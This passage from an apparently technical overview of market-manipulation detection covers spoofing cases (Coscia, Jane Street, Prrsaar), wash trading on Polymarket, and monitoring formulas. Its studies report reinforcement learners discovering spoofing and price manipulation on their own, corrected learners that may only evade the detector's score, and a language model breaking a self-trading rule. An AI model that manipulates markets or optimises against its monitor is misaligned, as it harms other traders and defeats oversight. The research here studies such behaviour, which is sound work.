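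| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91–264% |

Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. A high cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence of spoofing by itself. The difference between his small and large orders is more informative, because the small ones were about 445 times as likely to fill. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

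A monitor could calculate both fill rates from Coscia's trace alone. It would need counters as well as a temporal formula, because LTL cannot compare two totals. The rates don't rule out an innocent explanation, since a large order may be harder to fill than a small one. To test that explanation, an investigator needs to know how often other traders' large orders were filled, which Coscia's log does not show.

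The programs provided the most direct evidence. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". The programs canceled large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once the small orders had filled completely. They also canceled when a large order began to fill, which shows what they would do if the market reached a large order. An investigator who has such a program can test this by simulating a partial fill and checking whether the program cancels the rest of the order, which isn't possible with a person who trades by hand.

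Coscia's lawyers replied that the orders were real, that anyone could trade against them, and that thousands of trades had resulted. The Seventh Circuit held that the scheme was still deceptive because Coscia used real orders to create a false impression of where the market was moving. It upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence. In August 2025, the same court considered the question again in the case of three former JPMorgan traders. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that the court also rejected the traders' defense that their orders had not misrepresented an essential part of the bargain.

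### A program that learned to spoof

Coscia told a programmer what to build. Byrd investigated whether a program built only to maximize profit could arrive at the same strategy by itself. Byrd's simulated stock market had 500 traders who placed partly random orders, 500 who traded on private estimates of the stock's value, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book.

Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer to generate examples. It bought shares, placed large bids just below the best price, waited for other traders to push the price up, then sold its shares and canceled the bids. Byrd cut each trader's record into windows of 20 actions and trained a neural network to score each window from 0 to 1, with high scores for the spoofer's windows. The sequence of actions was enough for the final detector to identify the spoofer, without any prices or quantities. The detector used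 only whether each action placed or canceled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell. In testing, it wrongly flagged 36 windows and missed one.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning trader, a program that learns by trial and error how much long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation. One version could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. An unrestricted version could also place bids below the market, cancel them, and refresh them as the price moved. Nobody told it to spoof, but it learned to profit in much the same way as the hand-written spoofer, mainly at the expense of the traders who watched the order book.

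Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to correct this. Reward shaping reduces the reward r for closing a profitable position according to the detector's score s:

r′ = r × (1 − s)

A profit of $100 with a score of 0.8 therefore counts as only $20. Re-ranking changes the choice of action instead. The program adds each possible action to its recent history, calculates the score s(a) that would result, and chooses action a with a probability proportional to

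exp(Q(a) × (1 − s(a)))

where Q(a) is the expected long-run reward. Suppose a suspicious action has a Q of 2 and a score of 0.9, and the only alternative has a Q of 1 and a score of 0. Re-ranking lowers the probability of the suspicious action from 73 to 31 percent. Unlike a shield, it does not block the action. It also has an odd flaw: when Q(a) is negative, a high score makes the action *more* likely, because it moves the exponent toward zero.

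| Trader | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Learner with re-ranking | $21,871 | 0.043 |

Byrd concluded that the corrected learners made good profits without spoofing. Byrd states that "spoofing" in this experiment means only a high detector score, so the corrections trained the learners to avoid high scores. The detector had learned to recognize hand-written spoofers, and it might give a different kind of spoofing a low score.

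The profits give some reason to suspect this. The corrected learners earned about 40 times as much as the honest strategy, and most of the traders who watched the order book still lost around $85,000 each per day, compared with less than $2,000 when the learner could not cancel orders. Byrd attributes the extra profit to the corrected learners' wider choice of actions, which may be right, but milder spoofing that the detector missed would produce similar figures. Settling the question would require examining the learners' orders without relying on the detector.

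The experiment also raises a legal problem. Under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so Byrd infers that a firm whose program learns to spoof by accident might not be breaking the law.

### Newer learners and detectors

García Arenas reached a similar result with a mathematical model of a market maker that uses a learning algorithm. None of the market maker's actions is manipulative by itself, but the most profitable sequence of actions can be. The more willing the market maker is to hold a large position, the more often the algorithm manipulates the order book. Using Nasdaq data, García Arenas found that the conditions for learning to manipulate hold in real order books, and that two such algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation.

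A learner can also manipulate prices without canceling any orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program in a simulated market where even small trades move the price considerably. The program had to begin and end each session with no shares, and it learned to buy in 20 small steps, which pushed the price up, and then sell everything in the last step. When prices were not too volatile, it made a small but statistically significant profit after only 500 practice sessions. Its trading record would not violate the spoofing formula.

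Not every trading program learns to manipulate. Nandi and colleagues gave two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions. No session triggered the rules against spoofing patterns. The only alarms came from a separate rule against trading with oneself, which Sonnet broke in 10 of 30 market-making sessions with no warning and no restrictions on its orders.

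The lack of alarms is less informative in the sessions where a runtime enforcer also limited the total size of the model's open orders. The enforcer capped each side at twice the typical quantity at the best prices, but one of the rules needed three times that quantity to raise an alarm. Nandi and colleagues prove that this rule could never have fired under the cap, whatever strategy the model followed.

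Some newer detectors examine the rest of the order book as well as the suspect's orders. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes one for spoofing orders spread over several prices. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a model to predict price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges. They compared its predictions with and without a given order to estimate how much a spoofer would gain from placing it. By this measure, 31 percent of large orders on Coinbase could have worked as spoofs. That figure doesn't show how many were spoofs, because an honest order of the same size in the same place would have the same predicted effect. The data also lacked traders' identities, so they could not check whether the same person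 had traded on the other side.

García Arenas distinguishes spoofing from other misleading orders by whether the trader would prefer the order not to fill, which suggests a more direct test of intent for learning programs. A Q-learning program stores estimates of the future reward in different situations, so an investigator could compare its estimates for when the large order fills and when it does not. Byrd's unrestricted learner, for example, occasionally had catastrophic losses, probably when its large bids filled by accident. A record of a program's orders does not include its reward estimates, so a regulator would have to require firms to keep a copy of the program as it was when it traded.

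## Jane Street in India: what would the index have done otherwise?

In each round of Coscia's trading, the small and large orders went into the same market, so one order log recorded the whole scheme. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has accused the American trading firm Jane Street of a scheme across three markets: bank shares, futures on those shares, and options on an index of them. SEBI alleges that the firm moved the index by trading shares and futures, and profited through a much larger position in options. Jane Street denies any manipulation.

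SEBI made its case in an interim order of July 3, 2025, and the full text is in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI issued the order without first holding a hearing, so its findings are provisional.

### January 17, 2024

The Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. Traders can use options to bet on its level. A call pays the amount by which the index finishes above a chosen level, called the strike, and a put pays the amount by which it finishes below the strike. One set of Bank Nifty options expired on January 17, 2024. The index opened that morning at 46,574, about 1,550 points below its previous close, apparently because HDFC Bank had announced disappointing results.

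SEBI divided Jane Street's trading that day into two parts.

| Market | 9:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought 43.7 billion rupees (net) | Sold 53.7 billion rupees | Lost 0.6 billion |
| Bank Nifty options | Added 321 billion rupees of bearish exposure | Closed some positions and let others expire | Gained 7.3 billion |

The exposure of an options position is the value of the shares that would gain or lose as much as the options if the index moved slightly. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts, so it would gain from a fall in the index. With the positions it added that morning, a 1 percent fall would have earned it roughly 3.2 billion rupees on the options and cost it about 0.4 billion on the shares and futures.

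According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, which made calls expensive and puts cheap while Jane Street was selling calls and buying puts. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down, and it closed at 46,064. A put with a strike of 47,000 cost about 122 rupees at 9:22 and was worth 936 rupees a minute before the close.

Such a scheme is plausible because the options market was much larger than the market for the shares. Measured by exposure, trading in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times trading in the 12 banks' shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and most did not trade the shares. Jane Street accounted for 15 to 25 percent of the morning's trading in almost every bank stock it bought.

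### What one market's record leaves out

An investigator who saw only the trades in shares and futures would find that the firm bought heavily in the morning, sold everything in the afternoon and lost money, which looks like poor trading. The options trades alone look like a good forecast, because the firm bet on a fall and the index fell. Neither record on its own shows the pattern that SEBI objects to.

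The trades also went through different companies. India does not let foreign portfolio investors buy and sell the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary of Jane Street made the same-day share trades. Over the 27 months that SEBI examined, the group's Singapore company made 314 billion rupees on index options and lost 65 billion on stock futures, with no gain or loss on shares. In May 2025, SEBI alleges, the group pushed up another index, the Nifty, by buying futures near the close without buying shares, which monitoring the share market alone would not have detected.

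SEBI therefore treated four Jane Street companies as one trader and merged their records from all three markets. On this joint trace, a temporal formula can describe the January pattern:

G not (net ≥ 10 and options ≤ −5 × net and F (net ≤ 0))

Here "net" is the group's net purchases of shares and futures so far that day, in billions of rupees, and "options" is the change in its options exposure. The thresholds are invented. Jane Street's trading on January 17 breaches the rule, since the group bought 43.7 billion, added more than seven times as much bearish exposure, and later sold everything it had bought. Because the formula has no term for the index, a monitor could use it to find days worth investigating, but not to establish that the trading moved the index.

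SEBI ranked the trading days from January 2023 to March 2025 by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 on which options expired. After studying these minute by minute, it kept 17 and added one from an earlier review. On 15 of these 18 days, SEBI found the pattern seen on January 17. On the other three, the firm traded heavily only toward the close.

Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options on the 18 days and lost 2 billion on the bank shares and futures. SEBI cites this contrast as support for its case. However, SEBI chose nearly all of the days because the options profits were high, so if the firm traded the same way on other days and lost money on its options, those days would not be in the sample.

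SEBI barred the firm from trading in India and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, about $500 million. This sum matches the options profits from the 18 days plus 3.7 billion from three days in May 2025. SEBI therefore seems to have counted the whole profit as unlawful, without subtracting the losses on shares and futures or the profit the firm would have made without moving the index. To calculate that profit, SEBI would have needed to estimate what the index would have done otherwise. It lifted the ban later that month, after Jane Street deposited the money.

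### SEBI's measure of price impact

To show that Jane Street's trades affected prices, SEBI compared the price of each one with the last traded price (the price of the trade just before it) and added up the differences.

Suppose a share last traded at 100. Anyone can buy it immediately at 101 or sell it immediately at 100.

| Trade | Price | Firm's impact | Others' impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys | 101 | +1 | |
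| Another trader sells | 100 | | −1 |
| Firm buys | 101 | +1 | |
| Another trader sells | 100 | | −1 |
| Firm buys | 101 | +1 | |
| Another trader sells | 99 | | −2 |
| **Total** | | **+3** | **−4** |

SEBI calculated the impact of other traders by subtracting Jane Street's impact from the overall change in price, here −1. If Jane Street's total is large and positive and the price has barely moved, the total for everyone else must be large and negative. That negative total is therefore not independent evidence that the rest of the market was pushing the other way.

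The firm's total also rises by 1 every time the price bounces from 100 to 101, even if the price always falls back to 100. After a thousand bounces, the total would be +1,000 for a share worth about 100. This explains SEBI's enormous figures for January 17. In the morning, Jane Street's share purchases had an impact of +49,048 index points, and everyone else's trades had an impact of −49,194. If we could simply subtract Jane Street's impact, the index would have fallen from 46,574 to below zero. The afternoon figures were −55,714 and +55,401, so the same subtraction would have more than doubled the index.

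The measure uses only trades made while Jane Street was in the market, so it can't estimate what the index would have done without the firm. If the firm had not bought, some of the people who sold to it would have accepted a lower price, some would have waited, and other buyers might have appeared. A generator that constructs this alternative run needs a model of all these reactions.

The measure does provide evidence about how the firm traded. A buyer who wants a low price often posts a bid and waits. Of Jane Street's 34,673 purchases of ICICI Bank shares that morning, 7,512 were above the last traded price and only 1,705 were below it. We would expect this pattern from a trader trying to raise the price, but also from one in a hurry. Comparing Jane Street with other large buyers in a hurry would help separate the two explanations.

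### Jane Street's defense

In August 2024, Jane Street told SEBI that it had made the trades to "remove unwanted delta", meaning to reduce its exposure. It has since described them as ordinary index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). The firm's appeals to the Securities Appellate Tribunal concern access to SEBI's documents, but the lawyers have also argued about the trading itself.

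On September 4, 2026, Jane Street told the tribunal that two earlier surveillance reports had found no evidence of manipulation. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reported that both were prepared in late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange (NSE) and one by a SEBI department. The reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes January 17 but not the later days in SEBI's order. In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the NSE warned Jane Street that its trading looked manipulative. It is hard to judge how much the reports help the firm without knowing what tests the investigators used. Jane Street has asked for the data behind the NSE's report and for the exchange's correspondence with SEBI.

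A month later, the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, argued that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of what Jane Street did, and had risen when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). Some of SEBI's own figures support his argument. SEBI alleges that on July 10, 2024, Jane Street pushed the index down in the last hour by selling 28 billion rupees of shares and futures, and it describes the fall as sharp. But eight of the 11 bank futures the firm sold rose during its selling, and Bank Nifty futures rose from 52,283 to 52,312.

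These figures weaken SEBI's account of that hour, but they don't show that the sales had no effect, because prices might have risen further without them. SEBI has the same problem when prices move as it would expect. It alleges that Jane Street's purchases on January 17 either raised the index or supported it, which could be true whether the index rose or fell. Neither side can settle the matter from the direction of prices.

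SEBI replied on October 6 that Jane Street should explain its strategies instead of questioning the investigation. SEBI's lawyer said the regulator had already supplied more than 10 gigabytes of data, and that the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show it had not manipulated the market. SEBI also called the amount of data the firm wanted "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026).

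The tribunal finished hearing the dispute over documents on October 21 and reserved its decision, as Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported. The tribunal appears not to have ruled by early December. A decision for Jane Street would give it more records but would not settle whether it manipulated the index. SEBI has meanwhile accused two related Indian companies of distorting futures prices to profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

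### Three baselines

SEBI cites two rules in particular. One forbids knowingly creating a misleading appearance of trading, and the other forbids manipulating prices, which includes influencing a benchmark such as an index. Neither uses the American concept of an artificial price, on which the CFTC's case against Wilson failed. But to prove that a firm influenced an index, SEBI still needs a baseline to compare the index with, and at least three are available.

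| Baseline | Data needed | Party it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street makes no trades | All traders' orders in the three markets, and a model of their reactions | SEBI, if only the trades in shares and futures are removed; otherwise unclear |
| Jane Street makes the same trades in shares and futures but has no options | The firm's own trades and positions | SEBI |
| Jane Street carries out ordinary arbitrage | Simultaneous prices of shares and options, and all of the firm's positions | Jane Street on the direction of the trades, SEBI on their size |

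One possible baseline is a market in which Jane Street made no trades. In the Wilson case, an investigator could construct this baseline by deleting DRW's bids, since hardly anyone else was trading. Jane Street's purchases, by contrast, were up to a quarter of a busy market. Without them the index would almost certainly have been lower that morning, though by an unknown amount. That supports SEBI's case, but any purchase this large would almost certainly raise the index, even an honest one.

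The result is less clear if we also remove the options trades. SEBI explains in its order that arbitrage keeps the prices of options and shares in line. Jane Street's heavy selling in the options market would therefore have tended to pull share prices down while its purchases pushed them up. It is not obvious which effect was larger.

SEBI is better placed than Jane Street to model other traders' reactions. Jane Street asked for order logs that identify its counterparties. SEBI said it had supplied the prices, quantities and times but removed the names, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). SEBI considers the names irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion with the counterparties. The names could still matter for this baseline, since an analyst who can link orders from the same trader can better predict how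 that trader would have behaved if Jane Street hadn't traded.

SEBI repeatedly argues that Jane Street's trades in shares and futures made no economic sense by themselves. This is close to the test of a losing trade that makes money through another position. On January 17, the gain on options was 12 times the loss on shares and futures. Like that test, comparing the actual run with one in which the firm has no options position helps in judging its motive but does little to show the effect on the index, because the trades in shares and futures are the same in both runs.

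Honest hedgers would also fail this comparison, as they would the replay with Phillips's option deleted. The sizes of the positions are more informative. Jane Street's morning purchases offset only 14 percent of the bearish exposure it added. In the afternoon it began selling shares while its options position was still becoming more bearish, as it did until about 13:53. These sales increased its bet on a fall, whereas a firm trying to reduce that bet would have bought shares. Jane Street might have had offsetting positions elsewhere, such as in options on other indices, but it would have to produce records of them.

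**Ordinary arbitrage.** Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike amounts to selling the index at the strike plus the price of the call minus the price of the put. If this implied level is above the actual index, an arbitrageur can sell the index through options, buy the shares, and keep the difference whichever way the index moves. SEBI published enough option prices to check whether such an opportunity existed in the first eight minutes of trading. With a strike of 47,000, the figures are:

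| End of minute | Actual index | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

This is good evidence for Jane Street. By the end of the first minute, options traders were already valuing the index above any level it reached that day. Jane Street had started buying futures seconds after the opening, but it bought its first shares only 17 seconds before that minute ended. Its share purchases are therefore unlikely to have misled options traders into overvaluing the index. An arbitrageur who noticed the gap would have bought shares and sold the index through options, as Jane Street did.

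The size of the trades is harder to explain. An arbitrageur needs offsetting positions of about equal size, because any excess is a bet on the direction of the index. By 9:22, Jane Street had added 87.5 billion rupees of bearish exposure in options but had bought only 5.7 billion of shares and futures in the six main banks. The price gap had nearly closed by then, yet the firm added another 234 billion of bearish exposure before noon. Option prices for the rest of the morning would show whether the gap reopened.

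Arbitrage can also explain heavy selling near the close. Bank Nifty options pay out according to average share prices over the last half hour, so an arbitrageur sells shares during that time to receive about the same price. If the share and options positions are equal in size, pushing the index down earns nothing, because the loss on the shares cancels the gain on the options. If the options position is seven times as large, most of the gain remains.

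## Trades split between linked accounts

Jane Street's four companies openly belonged to one group, so SEBI could merge their records without first proving a connection. SEBI's order of September 16, 2026, concerns two companies with a less obvious link: Prrsaar Sampada, a stockbroker, and Chaubara Eats, a separate company that SEBI describes as related to Prrsaar. SEBI alleges that Prrsaar manipulated stock futures to profit from options, and that the same trading moved to Chaubara's account when the exchange started asking questions.

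### From one firm to the other

According to Prokerala's *SEBI cracks down on alleged futures-options manipulation, freezes Rs 28.12 crore* (2026), SEBI alleges that the firms first placed large options orders at prices above and below the market and left them open, then alternated between buying and selling futures on the same stock.

This could be profitable, as an example with invented numbers shows. A call option trades at 3.00 rupees, and the firm places one order to buy it at 2.80 and another to sell it at 3.20. The firm sells enough futures to push their price down. The call becomes cheaper, and the order at 2.80 fills. The firm then buys futures, the call becomes more expensive, and the order at 3.20 fills, making the firm 0.40 rupees on each option. The firm loses money on the futures because its sales lowered the price it received and its purchases raised the price it paid, but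 the profit on a large enough options position exceeds that loss.

SEBI says the firms chose small stocks whose prices they could move with little capital. The New Indian Express counts 23 stocks, 13 in Prrsaar's trading and 10 in Chaubara's. SEBI again cites futures trades "at prices away from the last traded price" as evidence of price impact, but comparing a trade with the last price cannot show what the price would have been without the firms' trading.

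The investigation began with alerts about Prrsaar's unusually large profits on options and its losses on futures on the same stocks. The National Stock Exchange asked the firm for explanations in February and March 2026. Prrsaar then stopped, but Chaubara traded in a similar way as late as August, according to Business Standard's *Sebi bars broker and related entity for cross-segment price manipulation* (2026). SEBI connected the two companies through their directors, according to Aseem Juneja's blog post *SEBI Catches India's "Jane Street"* (2026). A director of one is married to a director of the other, and the directors shared a home address, phone numbers and an email address.

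Like the order against Jane Street, this one is provisional. SEBI barred both companies and four individuals from the market until they deposit 281.2 million rupees (about $3 million). After that they may trade shares, but they may not trade equity derivatives until the investigation ends. SEBI said it was still investigating whether the two firms had also coordinated their trades.

According to the published account, each firm traded both futures and options, so the alert could detect the pattern from a single firm's records across the two markets. If Prrsaar had traded only the futures and Chaubara only the options, neither firm's records would have shown it.

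The link also matters when a pattern moves between accounts over time. Suppose an exchange wants nobody to repeat a pattern after a warning:

G (warned(x) → G not pattern(x))

If x stands for a single account, Chaubara complies, because the exchange had warned only Prrsaar. If x stands for a group of related accounts, the group is in breach.

### Two innocent records

Wash sales and matched orders are the simplest schemes that depend on a link between accounts. *Market Manipulation* (Baum, 2012) distinguishes them by who is trading. In a wash sale, the buyer and the seller are the same person. In matched orders, two or more people working together place opposite orders that agree in timing, size and price. Both schemes formally change ownership without changing anyone's economic position, and both create a false impression of active trading. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly,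 Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls both wash trading.

Suppose accounts P and Q leave this log, and nobody else is on the other side of their trades.

| Time | Account | Event | Account's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | P | Sells 500 at 20.00 | 500 → 0 |
| 10:00:01 | Q | Buys 500 at 20.00 | 0 → 500 |
| 10:07:30 | Q | Sells 500 at 20.00 | 500 → 0 |
| 10:07:30 | P | Buys 500 at 20.00 | 0 → 500 |

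P's two lines could come from an honest trader who sold some shares, changed their mind and bought them back. Q's could come from one who bought, saw the price stay still and sold. Together, the accounts have added 1,000 shares to the day's trading volume and ended with the same holdings they started with.

No formula that checks one account at a time can catch this. P and Q could each make the same trades, at the same times and prices, with strangers, and a fair monitor would have to accept each trace. A monitor that checks the two traces separately must therefore also accept them when P and Q trade with each other. The same argument ruled out the secret-bit rule, but there it applied to two runs of one program instead of two accounts in one run.

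Merging the records solves the problem if the monitor knows who owns each account. Let sell(a, b) mean that account a sells to account b:

∀a. ∀b. G (sell(a, b) → owner(a) ≠ owner(b))

Here a and b range over the accounts in a single joint trace, whereas HyperLTL's similar-looking quantifiers range over traces. With a fixed list of accounts, the quantifiers are only shorthand. Three accounts make nine ordered pairs, including each account with itself, so the formula abbreviates nine ordinary LTL formulas joined by "and". The monitor can look up the two owners whenever a trade occurs instead of going through the pairs.

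The formula is slightly stricter than American practice because it flags trades regardless of intent. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's definition of a wash trade, which Sirolly and colleagues quote, refers to trades entered without the intent to take a genuine market position. The monitor would also flag two desks of one bank that act independently and happen to trade with each other.

Matched orders are harder because the owners differ. One option is to look for reversals, in which a sells to b and b soon sells the same quantity q back:

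∀a. ∀b. ∀q. G not (sell(a, b, q) and F[0,d] sell(b, a, q))

This formula requires the identity of both sides of each trade, but no information about ownership. SEBI used a similar test on stock options at BSE, another Indian exchange. It found 291,643 trades between April 2014 and September 2015 in which traders reversed a position with the same counterparty, according to its *Adjudication Order in respect of Ambaashree Infratech Pvt. Ltd*. These made up 81.38 percent of all stock options trades on the exchange. Two strangers in a market with few traders will sometimes reverse a trade by accident, but accidents are unlikely to explain four-fifths of the trading.

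Conspirators can avoid this second formula by passing the shares through a third account. To catch them, the monitor needs a term such as linked(a, b). The log of trades does not determine that term's value, because three friends and three strangers could produce the same joint trace. A ban on trades between linked accounts is thus an ordinary trace property if the joint trace includes the links. Otherwise, a monitor can only estimate which accounts are linked.

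### What it takes to merge records

Even when investigators know which accounts are linked, they need to match records across brokers. An account number identifies a customer only at one broker, so each customer needs an identifier that all brokers share. The buyer's and seller's records of each trade also need a common trade number. Without one, the log above doesn't show whether P sold to Q, or P and Q each traded with somebody else at the same moment.

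The brokers' clocks also have to agree. Suppose P places a large buy order through one broker and cancels it at 0.50 seconds, while Q sells through another broker at 0.45 seconds. If the clock at P's broker is 0.04 seconds behind and the clock at Q's broker is 0.04 seconds ahead, the merged log puts the cancellation at 0.46 and the sale at 0.49. The spoofing formula requires the sale to come first, so the monitor reports nothing.

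The United States has built a very large merged record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It follows orders in US stocks and listed options from the broker that receives them to their execution or cancellation. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered the exchanges to create it in 2012, after investigators had struggled to reconstruct the May 2010 crash in share prices from separate records. Brokers have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time for most orders, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. The clock errors in the spoofing example would be within the brokers' limit, so an investigator would do better to use the exchanges' timestamps.

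The database does not cover futures, so an investigator who suspected someone of moving the price of index futures to profit from stock options would have to get the futures trading records elsewhere.

The database identifies each individual customer by a code derived from their tax number, which lets the SEC match one person's accounts at different brokers. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, citing security concerns. The change has little effect on finding wash sales by one person, but it makes relatives who trade for each other harder to find, because an investigator can no longer search the database for customers with the same address.

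In July 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 order on funding the database. The court objected that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The decision left the database in place, but the SEC and the exchanges needed a new way to pay for it.

### Finding links in a trading network

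Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens, has nearly the opposite problem. A public blockchain records every trade and the addresses of both sides, so anyone can assemble the joint trace. But Polymarket did not verify identities in the period Sirolly and colleagues studied, and one person could open thousands of accounts, known as wallets. It charged no trading fees, and users had a reason to inflate their volume because they expected Polymarket to give active traders a new cryptocurrency.

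Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023. It enforces the ownership formula at runtime but treats each wallet as a separate owner, so anyone can evade the block by opening a second wallet. In one market on the 2024 US election, two wallets passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. In another market, 16 wallets traded 95 shares along a chain of 985 sales.

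Sirolly and colleagues look for groups of wallets that keep closing their positions and trade mainly with one another. Their method has three steps.

1. Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1, the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when no more than 0.5 percent of its peak size remains.
2. The program repeatedly updates the scores. A wallet's new score is half its starting score plus half the average score of its trading partners, weighted by how much it traded with each. The scores eventually settle.
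3. For each market, the program chooses a cutoff and flags trades between two wallets that both score above it. It tries cutoffs from 0.8 to 0.99 and looks for one at which the wallets above it trade as little as possible with those below. If outsiders account for more than a tenth of the high scorers' trading at every cutoff, it flags nothing.

The second step separates wash traders from market makers, who also constantly open and close positions. For example, two colluding wallets might trade only with each other, while a market maker might trade only with customers who buy and hold.

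| Round | Each colluding wallet | Market maker | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Final | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The colluders keep their perfect scores. The market maker's customers lower its score to two-thirds, safely below any cutoff the program would use.

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to 29 billion shares that 1.33 million wallets had traded by October 2025. The scores settled after 12 rounds, and the program flagged 24.2 percent of the shares. The weekly percentage flagged peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent in mid-2025, and returned to about 20 percent in October 2025. The decline may mean that Polymarket stopped some of the wash traders, or that they learned to keep positions open and trade with outsiders.

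The flagged wallets have other suspicious features that the program did not use. Among wallets that scored at least 0.9 and had closed a position, 44 percent typically did so within a minute, compared with 6 percent of those below 0.8. This is weak evidence, because automated market makers also close positions quickly. Names and money transfers are stronger evidence. For example, 200 wallets with names beginning with "MAY" traded 116 million shares, almost entirely with one another, and together lost $57.86.

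The method also misses some wash trading. One wallet sold 12,000 shares to three others and bought them back, then repeated this 280 times with new partners while always keeping at least 3,000 shares. The program did not flag it with the chosen settings. The program also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, which concerned the 2024 presidential election, because no cutoff there separated the high scorers from everyone else. The lack of flags is therefore not evidence that those markets were clean.

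Other researchers report very different figures for the same exchange. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, apply the network method only to the markets in their study of geopolitical conflicts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only self-trades and immediate round trips. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) looks for wallets that trade mostly with a few partners.

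| Source | What it flagged |
|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | 24.2% of shares traded |
| Fan and colleagues | 13.8% of shares traded |
| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | 17.7% of wallets, with 3.9% of the money that buyers paid |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | 0.97% in the median market |

The periods, markets and units all differ. A wash trader can inflate the number of shares traded most cheaply by using contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidency, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and the network method flagged 98.5 percent of the shares. Wash trading therefore tends to look much smaller when measured in dollars than in shares.

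### Strangers who look linked

Two unrelated traders can end up trading mainly with each other, especially in a market that few people use. Sirolly and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring each wallet on its trading in all markets, since unrelated traders are unlikely to keep trading with each other across markets. Fan and colleagues used only the markets they were studying, which gives less protection. Even with data from all markets, fast trading programs may well trade with each other in many of them. If a few of these programs traded mostly with one another and closed their positions quickly, they would score close to 1 even without a common owner.

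Traders who follow the same signal cause a different error. Suppose two people independently program their wallets to buy whenever a certain poll improves. They will buy at the same moments and seldom trade with each other, so the network method is unlikely to link them, but a test for synchronized trading would. *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) recommends such a test as one of several steps. The test groups wallets that trade in the same direction in more than half of the periods examined over 30 days. Even two wallets that bought and sold at random would agree about half the time if they were active in the same periods, so many unrelated pairs could exceed that threshold. AI agents built on the same model might also trade alike even if their owners have no connection.

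Small error rates matter because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. The 1.33 million wallets on Polymarket form nearly 900 billion pairs. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce almost 900,000 false links.

*The Signal Credibility Index* also groups wallets that received their first deposit from the same address. This is better evidence of a common owner, except when the address belongs to a cryptocurrency exchange that sends money to thousands of unrelated customers, so the procedure excludes or discounts known exchange addresses. It still can't fully identify owners without verified identity data.

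For these reasons, a network score is more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for blocking trades automatically. The score can also change later. A wallet that scores 0.95 today may score 0.6 next month because its partners have started trading with other people, whereas a sale between two accounts with the same registered owner remains a breach whatever happens afterward.

Regulators can go further than outside researchers because they can demand bank records. The Pioneer's *Pump-and-dump operation* (2026) describes a case in which SEBI found that 226 connected people and companies had worked together to manipulate five Indian stocks. Some raised prices and volumes with synchronized trades, and members of the group later sold to investors who had received bulk text messages recommending the shares. SEBI traced the proceeds through a series of intermediaries set up to hide who received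 them. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2020, and SEBI issued its final order in June 2026.

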